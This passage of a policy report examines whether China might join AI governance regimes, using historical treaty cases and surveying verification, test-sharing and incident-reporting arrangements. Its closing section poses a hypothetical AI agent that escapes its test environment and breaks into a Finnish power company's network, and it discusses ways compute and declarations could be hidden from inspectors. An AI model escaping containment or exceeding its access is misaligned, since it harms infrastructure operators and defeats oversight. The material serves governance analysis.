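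A regime complex can also fail. Its institutions may contradict one another, and states may choose the forum with the weakest rules. A Chinese developer could cite a WAICO standard and an American developer could cite a Pax Silica text, without either submitting to a demanding test. Keohane and Victor therefore ask, among other things, whether the institutions fit together, whether anyone can hold members to account and whether the rules are clear. Current AI arrangements would score poorly on the last two criteria, because most are voluntary and few define what a member must do.

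The benefits on offer must also be credible. Under George W. Bush, the United States created the Asia-Pacific Partnership, a six-country group that included China and India, to develop and spread low-carbon technology. Keohane and Victor argue that it never realised its potential, partly because some in the Bush administration opposed any effort to limit warming, so few believed the benefits would come. An AI club led by the United States could face similar doubts, given how quickly the Trump administration suspended its technology deal with Britain.

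### An illustrative calculation for China

The sum below combines these theories, using invented numbers. Zero means that China stays outside and nothing else changes.

| What China considers | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of restraint | −5 | −5 |
| Lower risk from its own restraint | +2 | −3 |
| Club benefits | +4 | +1 |
| Fear that others will cheat undetected | −2 | −1 |

Counting only the first two lines, China free rides. Adding the club benefits would bring it in, but the fear of cheating still keeps it out.

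How much a state loses by restraining itself depends mainly on what the agreement demands. A duty to report incidents might mean a loss of 1 instead of 5, and a much smaller benefit could then make up the difference. China has more to lose from a pause when it believes it is close to overtaking the United States.

China would value lower risk more if its officials saw more of the danger as coming from their own laboratories. A serious accident at a Chinese developer might change this value more than any foreign argument. American restraint would also add to China's gain from joining, but only if it depended on China's restraint, because otherwise China would get the benefit without joining. If China valued this conditional restraint at 3, its total would rise from −1 to +2.

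Better verification would reduce the fear of cheating. If inspections or shared tests cut it from 2 to 0.5, the total would rise to +0.5. But inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets, and if China rated that risk at 1, the total would fall to −0.5. Verification helps here only if it reduces the fear of cheating by more than it adds to the fear of exposing secrets.

Allied states could replace the benefit of 4 with a penalty of 4 on outsiders. The gap between joining and staying out would be the same, but both options would be worse for China. Without the fear of cheating, China would get −3 by joining and −4 by staying out. It would join, but as in Gruber's argument, it would be 3 worse off than before the club existed, and it would have good reason to look for a way out. With the fear of cheating included, joining would be worth −5, so China would stay out and accept the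 penalty.

The club benefit is the least stable number because it includes only what China cannot get elsewhere. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to Chinese customers, it gave away part of what a club might have offered. Chinese industry can also reduce the benefit. If domestic chips supplied 3 of the 4 points, membership would add only 1, and the total would drop to −4. Withholding chips makes this more likely over time, since it gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market and their government a reason to subsidise them. An offer of chips would therefore be worth most to China while its own are still poor, which is also when American officials are most reluctant to make it.

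Other benefits last longer because China cannot supply them itself. It can build its own chips and test its own models, but it needs others for access to the European market, information about what happened inside American laboratories, and American restraint, which only Washington can offer.

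## How China joined, or stayed outside, earlier regimes

Since the 1940s, small and mostly Western groups of states have written rules on trade, banking, the ozone layer, weapons exports and cybercrime, usually without Beijing. China later joined several of these regimes, failed to get into others and worked to replace one. Its record helps test the theory of clubs by showing which incentives have moved Chinese governments.

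### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and foams. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed it on 16 September 1987. China had sent observers to a preparatory meeting in Rome the year before but did not sign.

The Montreal Protocol's founders pressed outsiders to join by barring members from trading CFCs, and later products containing them, with states that stayed out. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, use interviews with Chinese officials to show how this threat divided the Chinese government. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because their exports would otherwise lose foreign markets. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that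 substitutes would come from abroad and force newly built plants to close. The State Planning Commission thought China had neither the money nor the technology to replace CFCs.

China's ministries agreed that the country would not sign the Montreal Protocol until it guaranteed financial and technical help. China was in a strong position to wait because it made and used more ozone-depleting chemicals than any other developing country and could easily have made more. With India's support, China lobbied for an international fund, and its delegates proposed one at the members' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989. The members created the fund in London in June 1990. Donors planned to contribute $160 million over three years, and more if China and India joined.

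China ratified the amended Montreal Protocol in June 1991. The meeting that welcomed its decision also raised the fund to $200 million, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 17 countries had joined in the year since the London meeting.

The Montreal Protocol's rules changed before China joined. The trade restrictions had been in the text since 1987 without persuading China to sign, so they seem to have brought it to the negotiating table, while money from the protocol's fund persuaded it to join. Chinese companies have since received over $1 billion, more than a third of everything the fund has paid out, according to Dialogue Earth.

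The fund also gave donors influence over China after it joined. China missed its own voluntary targets for 1996, revised its methods and met the Protocol's freeze on CFCs in 1999. By then the fund had begun to pay for phasing out CFCs across whole industries in yearly instalments, and China received each instalment only if it had met that year's target.

Outsiders could check some of the Montreal Protocol's results. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the Protocol had banned, were rising again. A year later a team using measuring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Outsiders could not check an AI agreement this way, because air sampling cannot detect a training run.

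### The World Trade Organization

The founders of the trade regime had more leverage over China than the founders of the CFC regime did. Twenty-three governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947. The Republic of China was one of them, but it withdrew in 1950, after losing the mainland and retreating to Taiwan. In July 1986, Beijing asked to resume China's seat. The talks took fifteen years, during which the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced GATT, and China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001.

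China's main aim in joining the World Trade Organization was reliable access to export markets. The US Congress reviewed China's normal tariff status every year and could have ended it, which would have raised tariffs sharply on most Chinese goods. A US law passed in 2000 made that status permanent once China joined. To join, China had to agree on market access with each member that wanted a bilateral deal, and it did not reach agreement with the United States until November 1999.

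When China joined the WTO, the general rules stayed the same, but China accepted extra duties that most members did not have. For fifteen years, other members could use a harsher method to calculate anti-dumping tariffs on Chinese goods, and for twelve years they could restrict sudden surges of Chinese imports. China also gave up export taxes on most products. Its leaders evidently thought staying out would be worse, and reformers such as Premier Zhu Rongji wanted to use foreign commitments to push through changes at home.

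Those extra duties changed Chinese policy. The United States, the EU and Japan complained about Chinese limits on rare earth exports, WTO judges ruled against China in 2014, and China removed the quotas and export taxes the following year. Beijing clearly obeyed an international ruling, even though doing so somewhat weakened its industrial policy. American officials object that China kept subsidies and state controls that the WTO's rules barely cover. The United States has since weakened the system by blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

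### Two financial bodies

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee look more like the allied AI arrangements, because neither is based on a treaty. Both publish standards that governments write into their own laws.

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with sixteen members to fight money laundering. Members evaluate one another, and the group publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with suspicion. China was never on a list, but its banks were expanding abroad, and the government wanted help tracing money that corrupt officials had moved out of the country. China became an observer in 2005, passed an anti-money-laundering law in October 2006 and became a full member in June 2007.

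China changed its law to meet the FATF's existing standards, then spent until 2012 correcting faults that the evaluators had found. Foreign assessors visited again in July 2018, and a year later a Chinese official took over the group's rotating presidency. These visits are good evidence that Beijing will let outsiders examine how it regulates a sensitive industry if every other member faces the same examination.

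The Basel Committee sets standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Central bank governors from a group of rich economies created it at the end of 1974. China used the Committee's work selectively while it was not a member. In 2003 its bank regulator said China would keep to the 1988 standard for some years after others had moved to the next one.

The Committee admitted China more to meet its founders' needs than in response to Chinese demands. The 2008 financial crisis had begun in Western banks, and the G20's leaders wanted bodies like the Committee to include the large emerging economies. In March 2009, the Committee invited China and six other countries to join. China joined under the existing rules but gained influence over later ones, taking part in writing the Basel III standards, which appeared in December 2010. Later, a related body, the Financial Stability Board,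 gave the largest banks from emerging economies until 2025 to meet a new rule on absorbing losses, six years longer than other large banks. All the emerging-economy banks on its list at the time were Chinese.

### Nuclear and missile exports

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting as the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on their nuclear exports. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but they could found the group together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

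China tested its own nuclear bomb in 1964 but did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The United States refused to put a 1985 agreement with China on civil nuclear cooperation into effect until 1998, after China had tightened its export controls and promised to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 under the group's existing guidelines.

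Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave China a veto, because the group decides by consensus. India applied to join in 2016, and China has helped keep it out, arguing that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After joining, China also agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan. It said an earlier contract covered them. The United States disagreed, and the group had no way to settle the dispute.

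The G7 set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit exports of missiles able to carry a nuclear weapon. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies in 1991 over missile technology for Pakistan. It lifted them in 1992, when China promised to follow the regime's guidelines, and imposed new sanctions in 1993. In 1998 the Clinton administration encouraged China to join, and China said it would study the idea. China published its own missile export list in 2002, which largely matched the regime's, and applied to join in 2004.

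By then the United States was unwilling to admit China. American officials said that Chinese companies were still selling missile technology and that Beijing was not enforcing its new controls. The regime admits members by consensus, and it has never accepted China, although Russia joined in 1995 and India in 2016. The founders had obtained a Chinese promise and a Chinese control list without admitting China, but they had lost the chance to question Chinese officials inside the group.

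The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and civilian technologies with military uses, including some chips. It began in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and replaced a Cold War body that had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and China. China held talks with the members in 2004 but has not joined. Western governments had little reason to press China to join, since several of them restrict sales of the same technologies to it. Russia's membership shows the risk of admitting a rival to a group that works by consensus. Since 2022 Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists, and allied governments have coordinated new controls outside the arrangement.

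China never joined the Australia Group, through which mostly Western states began coordinating controls on chemical exports in 1985. But it helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, a universal treaty that bans chemical weapons for every member, and became an original party in 1997. China has since accepted hundreds of visits by international inspectors to its sites.

### The procurement agreement

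Some WTO members have a separate agreement that opens their government contracts to one another's companies. It grew out of a 1979 code among mostly rich economies. When China joined the WTO, it promised to negotiate entry to this agreement, and it applied in December 2007.

China has made at least seven offers to join, the seventh in October 2019, and the members have accepted none of them. They want China to open more purchasing by local governments and state-owned enterprises, and to lower the contract values above which foreign companies could bid. Membership would give Chinese companies better rights to bid for public contracts abroad, but China would have to give up a tool it uses to support domestic industries. After years of talks, it has not agreed to do so, and the members have not relaxed their demands.

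### How the Budapest Convention spread

The Council of Europe, which produced the AI convention, wrote the first international treaty on cybercrime two decades earlier, with help from the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. It opened the treaty for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001.

Parties to the Budapest Convention must criminalize acts such as breaking into a computer, give investigators powers to preserve and seize data, and help one another obtain electronic evidence. An outside state joins through almost the same process as an applicant to the AI convention, including the consent of every party. Officials first review the applicant's laws and its safeguards for rights (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025, *From Budapest to Hanoi*).

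Despite this gate, the convention had 82 parties by June 2026, and the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists another 13 states as invited to join. Four of the 13 (Kazakhstan, Kenya, Malaysia and Mozambique) also signed WAICO's founding agreement. The convention has influenced states beyond its members, as about 85% of the world's states have drawn on it when writing their own laws, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

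China, Russia and India never joined the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. *Towards a UN-Centric Cybercrime Treaty* (Zhang and Creemers, 2024) reviews Chinese legal writing to explain why China objected. Chinese experts disliked some provisions, particularly one letting investigators reach data stored in another country without that government's permission. But Zhang and Creemers treat this as a secondary reason, since the convention could not bind China unless it joined. Beijing mainly wanted a treaty made at the UN, and it saw the spread of a regional one as a threat to the UN's place in world politics. China had also had no part in drafting the convention.

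Several of the same Chinese scholars praised the convention's legal quality, and some said it had guided China's own cybercrime laws. China could therefore adopt much of the convention's content while rejecting the treaty itself.

### A second treaty at the UN

Western governments spent years urging other states to join the Budapest Convention and arguing that the world did not need another cybercrime treaty. Russia sent UN members its own draft in 2017, and two years later it proposed that the General Assembly open negotiations. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2019) lists China and India among the proposal's 47 co-sponsors. On 27 December 2019, the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 in favour, with 33 abstentions (United Nations, 2019).

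The Western states lost the vote but joined the talks, which began in 2022. According to Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, the delegates settled the list of crimes only in the last session, in August 2024. Iran then forced seven votes to try to remove human rights safeguards, and each time only about twenty countries supported it. The General Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 24 December 2024.

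The UN convention draws heavily on the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe's *Conventions on cybercrime* (2024) finds their core offences and investigative powers "more or less identical". The UN negotiators added crimes such as sharing intimate images without consent, but left out the faster methods of obtaining evidence that Budapest's members had agreed in a 2022 protocol. They also limited much of the cooperation to serious crimes, meaning those that carry a sentence of at least four years, while Budapest's members can seek electronic evidence of any offence.

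Russia had wanted a much broader treaty. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* contrasts Russia's original proposals, which covered subversion and discrediting the authorities, with the treaty on hacking and fraud that it got. Western governments thus kept most of their rules, and China got the forum it wanted. In return, the West accepted weaker entry requirements, since any state may join the UN convention without a review of its laws. Critics quoted by Propp and Kennedy-Mayo fear that repressive governments will interpret the safeguards as they please.

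### Where the UN convention stands

The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. China, Russia and the EU signed that day, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Germany, Canada, India and Norway followed in 2026. The United States has not signed, and its State Department told The Record after the ceremony that it was still reviewing the text.

By 4 December 2026 the UN Cybercrime Convention had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it, and all three refused to accept the clause that would send disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also opted out of the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images. Russia's government plans to send the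 convention to parliament with its own reservations, Meduza reports.

The General Assembly asked for an additional protocol when it adopted the UN Cybercrime Convention, and governments are already arguing over it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to make it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI. Companies that provide advertising, technical support or payments could be liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft is broader and covers extremism, some statements about history and the criminal use of AI.

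The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before they agree to new offences. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States considers the talks premature because nobody has yet tested the convention in practice. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol.

### What this suggests about a European-made AI treaty

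The Budapest Convention on cybercrime shows that a Council of Europe treaty can spread far beyond Europe without China. But it took almost 25 years to reach 82 parties, even with a practical benefit for members. Police investigating a ransomware case, for example, can use it to request evidence held abroad. The Council of Europe's AI convention offers new members no comparable benefit, so it may well grow more slowly.

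China would probably not join the AI convention even if it liked the text. It admired much of the Budapest Convention and still stayed out, although that treaty, unlike the AI convention, placed no obligations on its members concerning elections or the independence of judges. European rules are more likely to reach China through a UN text that borrows from them. That happened with cybercrime because the Budapest Convention contained detailed offences and procedures to copy. The AI convention has no tests for frontier models or deadlines for reporting incidents, so a UN drafter who wanted those would have to draw on the EU's AI Act or the evaluation network's methods.

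Western states also lost control of when negotiations began. They opposed a UN negotiation until a majority outvoted them, and then had to defend their rules in talks that Russia had started. WAICO's 38 members could form the core of a similar majority on AI. The Chinese and Russian protocol proposals suggest that AI talks started this way might give false information a higher priority than models that can plan a cyberattack.

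The two cybercrime treaties have coexisted, however. More than ten states joined the Budapest Convention during the UN talks, and the Council of Europe credits the talks with raising interest in its own treaty. Some states may use the UN convention as a step towards joining Budapest, but the UN convention's weaker rules could also become the ones most states settle for. Only three states have ratified the UN convention, so it is too early to tell which will happen.

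### The cases compared

The entries below are rough judgements about China's situation when it made its choice.

| Regime | Outcome for China | Material benefit | Cost of staying out | Say over the rules | Ability to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Joined 1991 | High: money and technology | High: lost export markets | High: won a fund before entry | High: reports and air samples |
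| WTO | Joined 2001 | High: secure markets | High: yearly tariff threat | Low before entry | High: trade data and rulings |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Joined 2004 | Medium: civil nuclear trade | Medium | None before entry, a veto after | Medium: inspections in buyer states |
| FATF | Joined 2007 | Medium: trust in its banks | Medium: possible suspicion | None before entry, a veto after | High: visits by assessors |
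| Basel Committee | Joined 2009 | Medium: standing of its banks | Low | Helped to write Basel III | Medium: bank data and peer review |
| Missile regime | Not admitted | Medium: status and trade | Medium: US sanctions | None | Low: mostly intelligence |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Outside | Low | Low | None | Low |
| Procurement agreement | Still negotiating | Medium: foreign contracts | Low | None until entry | Medium: published tenders |
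| Budapest Convention | Refused | Low: faster evidence | Low: other legal channels | None at the founding | Low |
| UN cybercrime convention | Signed 2025, not ratified | Low: similar tools | Low | High: equal part in drafting | Low |

China has joined Western-made regimes most readily when membership brought something valuable. The ozone fund paid only members, and WTO membership was the way to get permanent American tariff rates. China has resisted joining when it had little to lose by staying out. Beijing complained that others had written the cybercrime rules without it, but others had also written the WTO's rules, and China accepted those on worse terms than most members. This objection therefore seems to keep China out mainly when little else is at stake.

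The founders of earlier regimes rarely rewrote their rules to let China in. In the financial bodies, China accepted the existing rules and influenced the next version. Only the ozone regime changed substantially before China joined, because China and India could have ruined it from outside by producing more CFCs. China's frontier AI developers give it similar power over any limit on AI.

Verification explains less about whether China joined than the other columns do. China joined some groups with strong checks and one with weak ones. It has accepted foreign assessors and inspectors when the same procedure applied to every member, as in the FATF and the Chemical Weapons Convention. This record is better evidence of what Beijing might allow than its general statements about sovereignty.

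Most allied AI arrangements resemble the Budapest Convention more than the Montreal Protocol, because China loses little by ignoring them. The EU's AI Act comes closest to the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, but it has no equivalent of the Protocol's fund. Pax Silica is more like the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members had security reasons to keep China out.

### Limits of the record

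Ten cases cannot show which incentive was decisive, because several usually operated together. When China joined the ozone regime in 1991, it faced a trade threat, was offered money from a fund and, as Zhao and Ortolano stress, wanted to look like a responsible power. There is no way to know whether it would have joined without the fund.

China was also much weaker when it joined the WTO in 2001. It produced about 4% of the world's economic output then, compared with about 17% now, and it needed foreign markets and technology on almost any terms. Today it can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports and can found its own organisation, so it would probably refuse second-class membership in a Western group. The United States led or backed most of these regimes but now rejects global governance of AI.

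Another difficulty is how long China took to join earlier regimes after they were founded: four years for the ozone treaty, 18 for the FATF, 29 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group and 34 for the Basel Committee. Even a four-year delay would span several generations of AI models.

AI also differs from the earlier technologies. CFCs had substitutes, and some CFC makers expected to profit from selling them. Reactors and missiles are large, and few factories can build them, but anyone can copy the weights of a published model within hours.

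Most of the regimes that China joined also placed no limits on its own military power. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts what members export, not what they build for themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention did ban a weapon, but the major powers had largely come to regard it as expendable. Limits on frontier models would apply to a technology that the Chinese and US governments both consider central to their future strength. The nearest precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which both countries signed on 24 September 1996 but neither has ratified.

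## What a link between allied and Chinese arrangements would need

China drew on the Budapest Convention for its own cybercrime laws without joining it. Links between AI arrangements could work similarly. Each side would keep its own organisations and rules but use something the other produces, such as a warning or a test result. Some links need little more than a shared vocabulary, but others would require each government to trust evidence from inside the other's data centres. Engineers have yet to build much of the technology for that.

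### Common definitions

The two sides use different criteria to decide which models to regulate. The EU's strictest duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training a model, while China's security assessment depends on whether a service for the Chinese public could influence opinion. If a Chinese company offers a powerful coding model only to foreign businesses, the EU's rules may apply while China's do not.

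A compute threshold is at least easy to translate between the two arrangements. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that authorities in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures. Developers can also stay below a threshold by improving an existing model or by training a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation).

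A common list of dangerous capabilities looks easier to agree on. The EU's code of practice names four main systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. China's 2025 safety framework also covers the first three. Manipulation would be harder to include, because Chinese regulators treat some political speech as harmful content.

A link would also need a common definition of an AI incident, since published counts differ widely. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026) cites Stanford University's figure of 362 AI incidents in 2025 and a British research centre's figure of 1,664 cases of AI acting out of control, recorded by August 2026. The figures cover different periods, and the two groups also count different things.

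Both sides already have reporting deadlines that officials could compare, although China's come from general cybersecurity rules and not from AI law.

| | EU code of practice | Chinese cybersecurity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Harm to networks, data or online services |
| Classification | By type of harm | Four grades of severity |
| Deadline for first report | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |
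| Recipient | European Commission | Chinese regulators and police |

Serious disruption of critical infrastructure counts as urgent under both systems, so it could be the first shared category. The Paris Call's signatories added "AI control incidents" and "precursor signals of serious harm" but did not define either term.

One reported near miss would fit none of these categories well. According to Huxiu, which cites CNN, a US military analyst used a chatbot in spring 2026 to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the case. Two nuclear powers could have clashed, even though no agent had escaped and no network had failed. A definition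 for the US–China channel should therefore include AI errors that set off military action.

The two governments would also have to agree on who applies the definition. Huxiu reported that in late September they had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report, and that China opposed letting one side set the threshold alone.

### Sharing test methods and safety research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far four kinds of joint research with a rival carry four dangers. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or create a chance for sabotage.

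| Kind of work | Example | Main concern | Difficulty for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Hidden flaws that let one side fake compliance | Lower |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an incident | Standards that favour one side's companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Misuse or tampering | Higher |
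| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Disclosure of sensitive methods | Higher |

These ratings come from reasoning about each field, not from experiments, and the researchers do not advise against the harder kinds. Evaluations also vary in how much they disclose. Two rivals can test whether a model produces biased or false answers without disclosing much, but a good test for biological weapons draws on knowledge of what a weapon-maker would need.

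Elicitation methods are similarly sensitive. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A government that shared a new technique like this would be helping the recipient get more out of its own models.

The safest tests to share are therefore often the least relevant to catastrophic risk. Institutes could address this by sharing procedures and keeping the dangerous questions private. They could agree on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how to score the answers, while each writes its own questions on pathogens.

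The Cold War offers a precedent for sharing a safety method without revealing related secrets. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Early versions of the locks were simple enough to explain without describing the weapons.

Chinese researchers have been American researchers' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017. Unofficial dialogues have also covered compute thresholds, model registration and risk evaluation, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommend bringing more scientists into such talks. They work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory with a centre for cooperative monitoring.

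### Mutual recognition of tests

Exchanging methods still leaves each government to run every test itself. Other industries show how much preparation mutual recognition takes.

In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to work towards accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement did little until they revised it in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration then assessed the inspectors of all 28 EU countries, one country at a time, and finished in July 2019. The two sides were allies with similar laws and long experience of inspecting factories.

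Since September 2020, an aviation safety agreement has allowed the EU and China to rely partly on each other's certification, but European regulators still examine Chinese airliners themselves. In 2025 the head of the EU's aviation safety agency expected its review of China's C919 airliner to take another three to six years.

Computer security has a narrower arrangement, the Common Criteria. Its members automatically accept each other's certificates only for basic levels of assurance or for product types with jointly agreed requirements. They also periodically check one another's certification bodies. China has not joined, although it uses the underlying standard at home.

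All three arrangements depend on an agreed test, confidence in the people who run it and a product that stays the same after testing. AI falls short on all three. The evaluation network has only just completed its first guide, no allied institute has assessed a Chinese institute, and a company can alter a model overnight. A digital fingerprint of the file can at least confirm that two institutes tested the same version of an open-weight model, but for a closed model they have to rely on the company's assurance.

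Institutes also need to agree on how much two results may differ. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and two institutes each test it with 500 prompts drawn at random from a large pool. The margin of error for each score is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

In 19 cases out of 20, chance alone would make the two scores differ by no more than 3.7 points. Without an agreed tolerance, a harmless difference could look like cheating.

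Allied and Chinese institutes are therefore unlikely to fully recognize each other's test results soon. They could begin by treating those results as evidence that may justify fewer tests. The Paris Call's signatories have promised to publish findings in a standard format, which would make them easier to compare, but they have not promised to accept anyone else's.

### What each method of verification can show

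Inspectors can learn little from a test result about models that a developer has kept hidden. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors must confirm both that the work a state declares follows the rules and that the state has no large undeclared projects. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that an ideal scheme would do this while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

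| Method | What it can show | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company declarations | What developers admit | Whatever the form asks for | Works today if developers are honest |
| Inspection of data centres | Which chips are present and whether they run | Hardware, layout and security systems | Works today |
| Chip accounting | Who owns chips and roughly where they are | The size and location of computing capacity | Partly works today |
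| Checks built into hardware | How much computation chips performed, and perhaps its purpose | Possibly details of models and data | Needs research |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Little, unless a government uses the evidence openly | Works today, with gaps |

Outsiders can test declarations against records that cloud companies already keep for billing. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a company that disguises its work.

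Inspectors can count chips and read serial numbers, but they cannot tell what the chips are computing by looking at them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that permitted and prohibited computations do not leave different physical traces. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a comparison with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside but carried different warheads, which experts could tell apart by physical measurement.

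Even a count of servers can be wrong. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that a smuggling ring sent the real servers to China and then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines run.

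Chip accounting, which follows each chip from the factory to its owner, is more practical than searching for secret data centres, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also argues. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, but its survey of large data centres had located only 15% of the total (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

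A site of that size, with ten thousand H100s, could still reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. This assumes that each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and perhaps 40% of that in a long training run. A run fifty times larger would take the same site about four years, so hidden sites threaten an agreement with a low threshold much more than one with a high threshold.

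Tracking new chips would stop the stock of hidden chips from growing. Allied states and Taiwan could do this for most advanced chips, but Chinese factories make AI chips too, and outsiders could track those only with Beijing's consent.

Trusted servers could confirm a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal from a server in Singapore takes no more than four milliseconds to reach a chip and come back, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and easy for the chip's owner to comply with. They think regulators could introduce it within about a year, but it wouldn't track chips in transit or storage.

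Checks inside the chip could reveal more about its use. A meter might count its operations, or a developer might save records during training that an inspector could later replay in part. Ansari says both need research. One estimate in Ansari's review is that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that putting enough of it into use would take four more years. An agreement that relied on this hardware might therefore have to wait five and a half to eight years.

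China would also have to trust chips that an American company designed. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. Baker and colleagues discuss separate devices that both sides would examine before attaching them to existing chips, but these devices also need research.

Intelligence gathering is the only check that doesn't require a rival's agreement. In their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. However, intelligence is hard to use in public because showing the evidence may expose its source. Whistleblowing also requires no new technology, but a Chinese engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors would risk prosecution for espionage.

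Current verification methods are much better at finding computing power than at showing how it was used. They could help check a declaration of large data centres, but they could not prove that a developer had followed a safety rule during training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off chips if the parties cannot confirm what the chips are doing, and to let inspectors confirm that they are off. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept that requirement for its leading developers.

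### A break-in in Finland

An incident alert is far less demanding, but today's arrangements would struggle to handle even that. Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent that looks for software flaws. One Friday night the agent leaves its test environment and, using rented servers in a third country, enters the control network of a Finnish electricity company. Finland belongs to the EU and NATO and has signed the Paris Call, so it has more channels for an alert than most countries.

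1. The Chinese company notices first. China's reporting rules mainly concern harm to networks inside China, so the company could argue that they do not apply. It must report to the European Commission if its model is on the EU market and carries systemic risk. If the agent runs on an unreleased model, the company probably has no duty to tell anyone in Europe.

2. The Finnish company finds the intrusion on Saturday. EU cybersecurity law requires it to warn the Finnish authorities within 24 hours, and Finland must inform other EU states that the incident affects. At this stage investigators see an unknown hacker on a rented server, with nothing to point to an AI agent or a Chinese company. They have no duty to contact Beijing.

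3. Finland can alert the other Paris Call signatories, but they have no duty to forward the warning. It could reach Anthropic and OpenAI while missing the American and Chinese governments.

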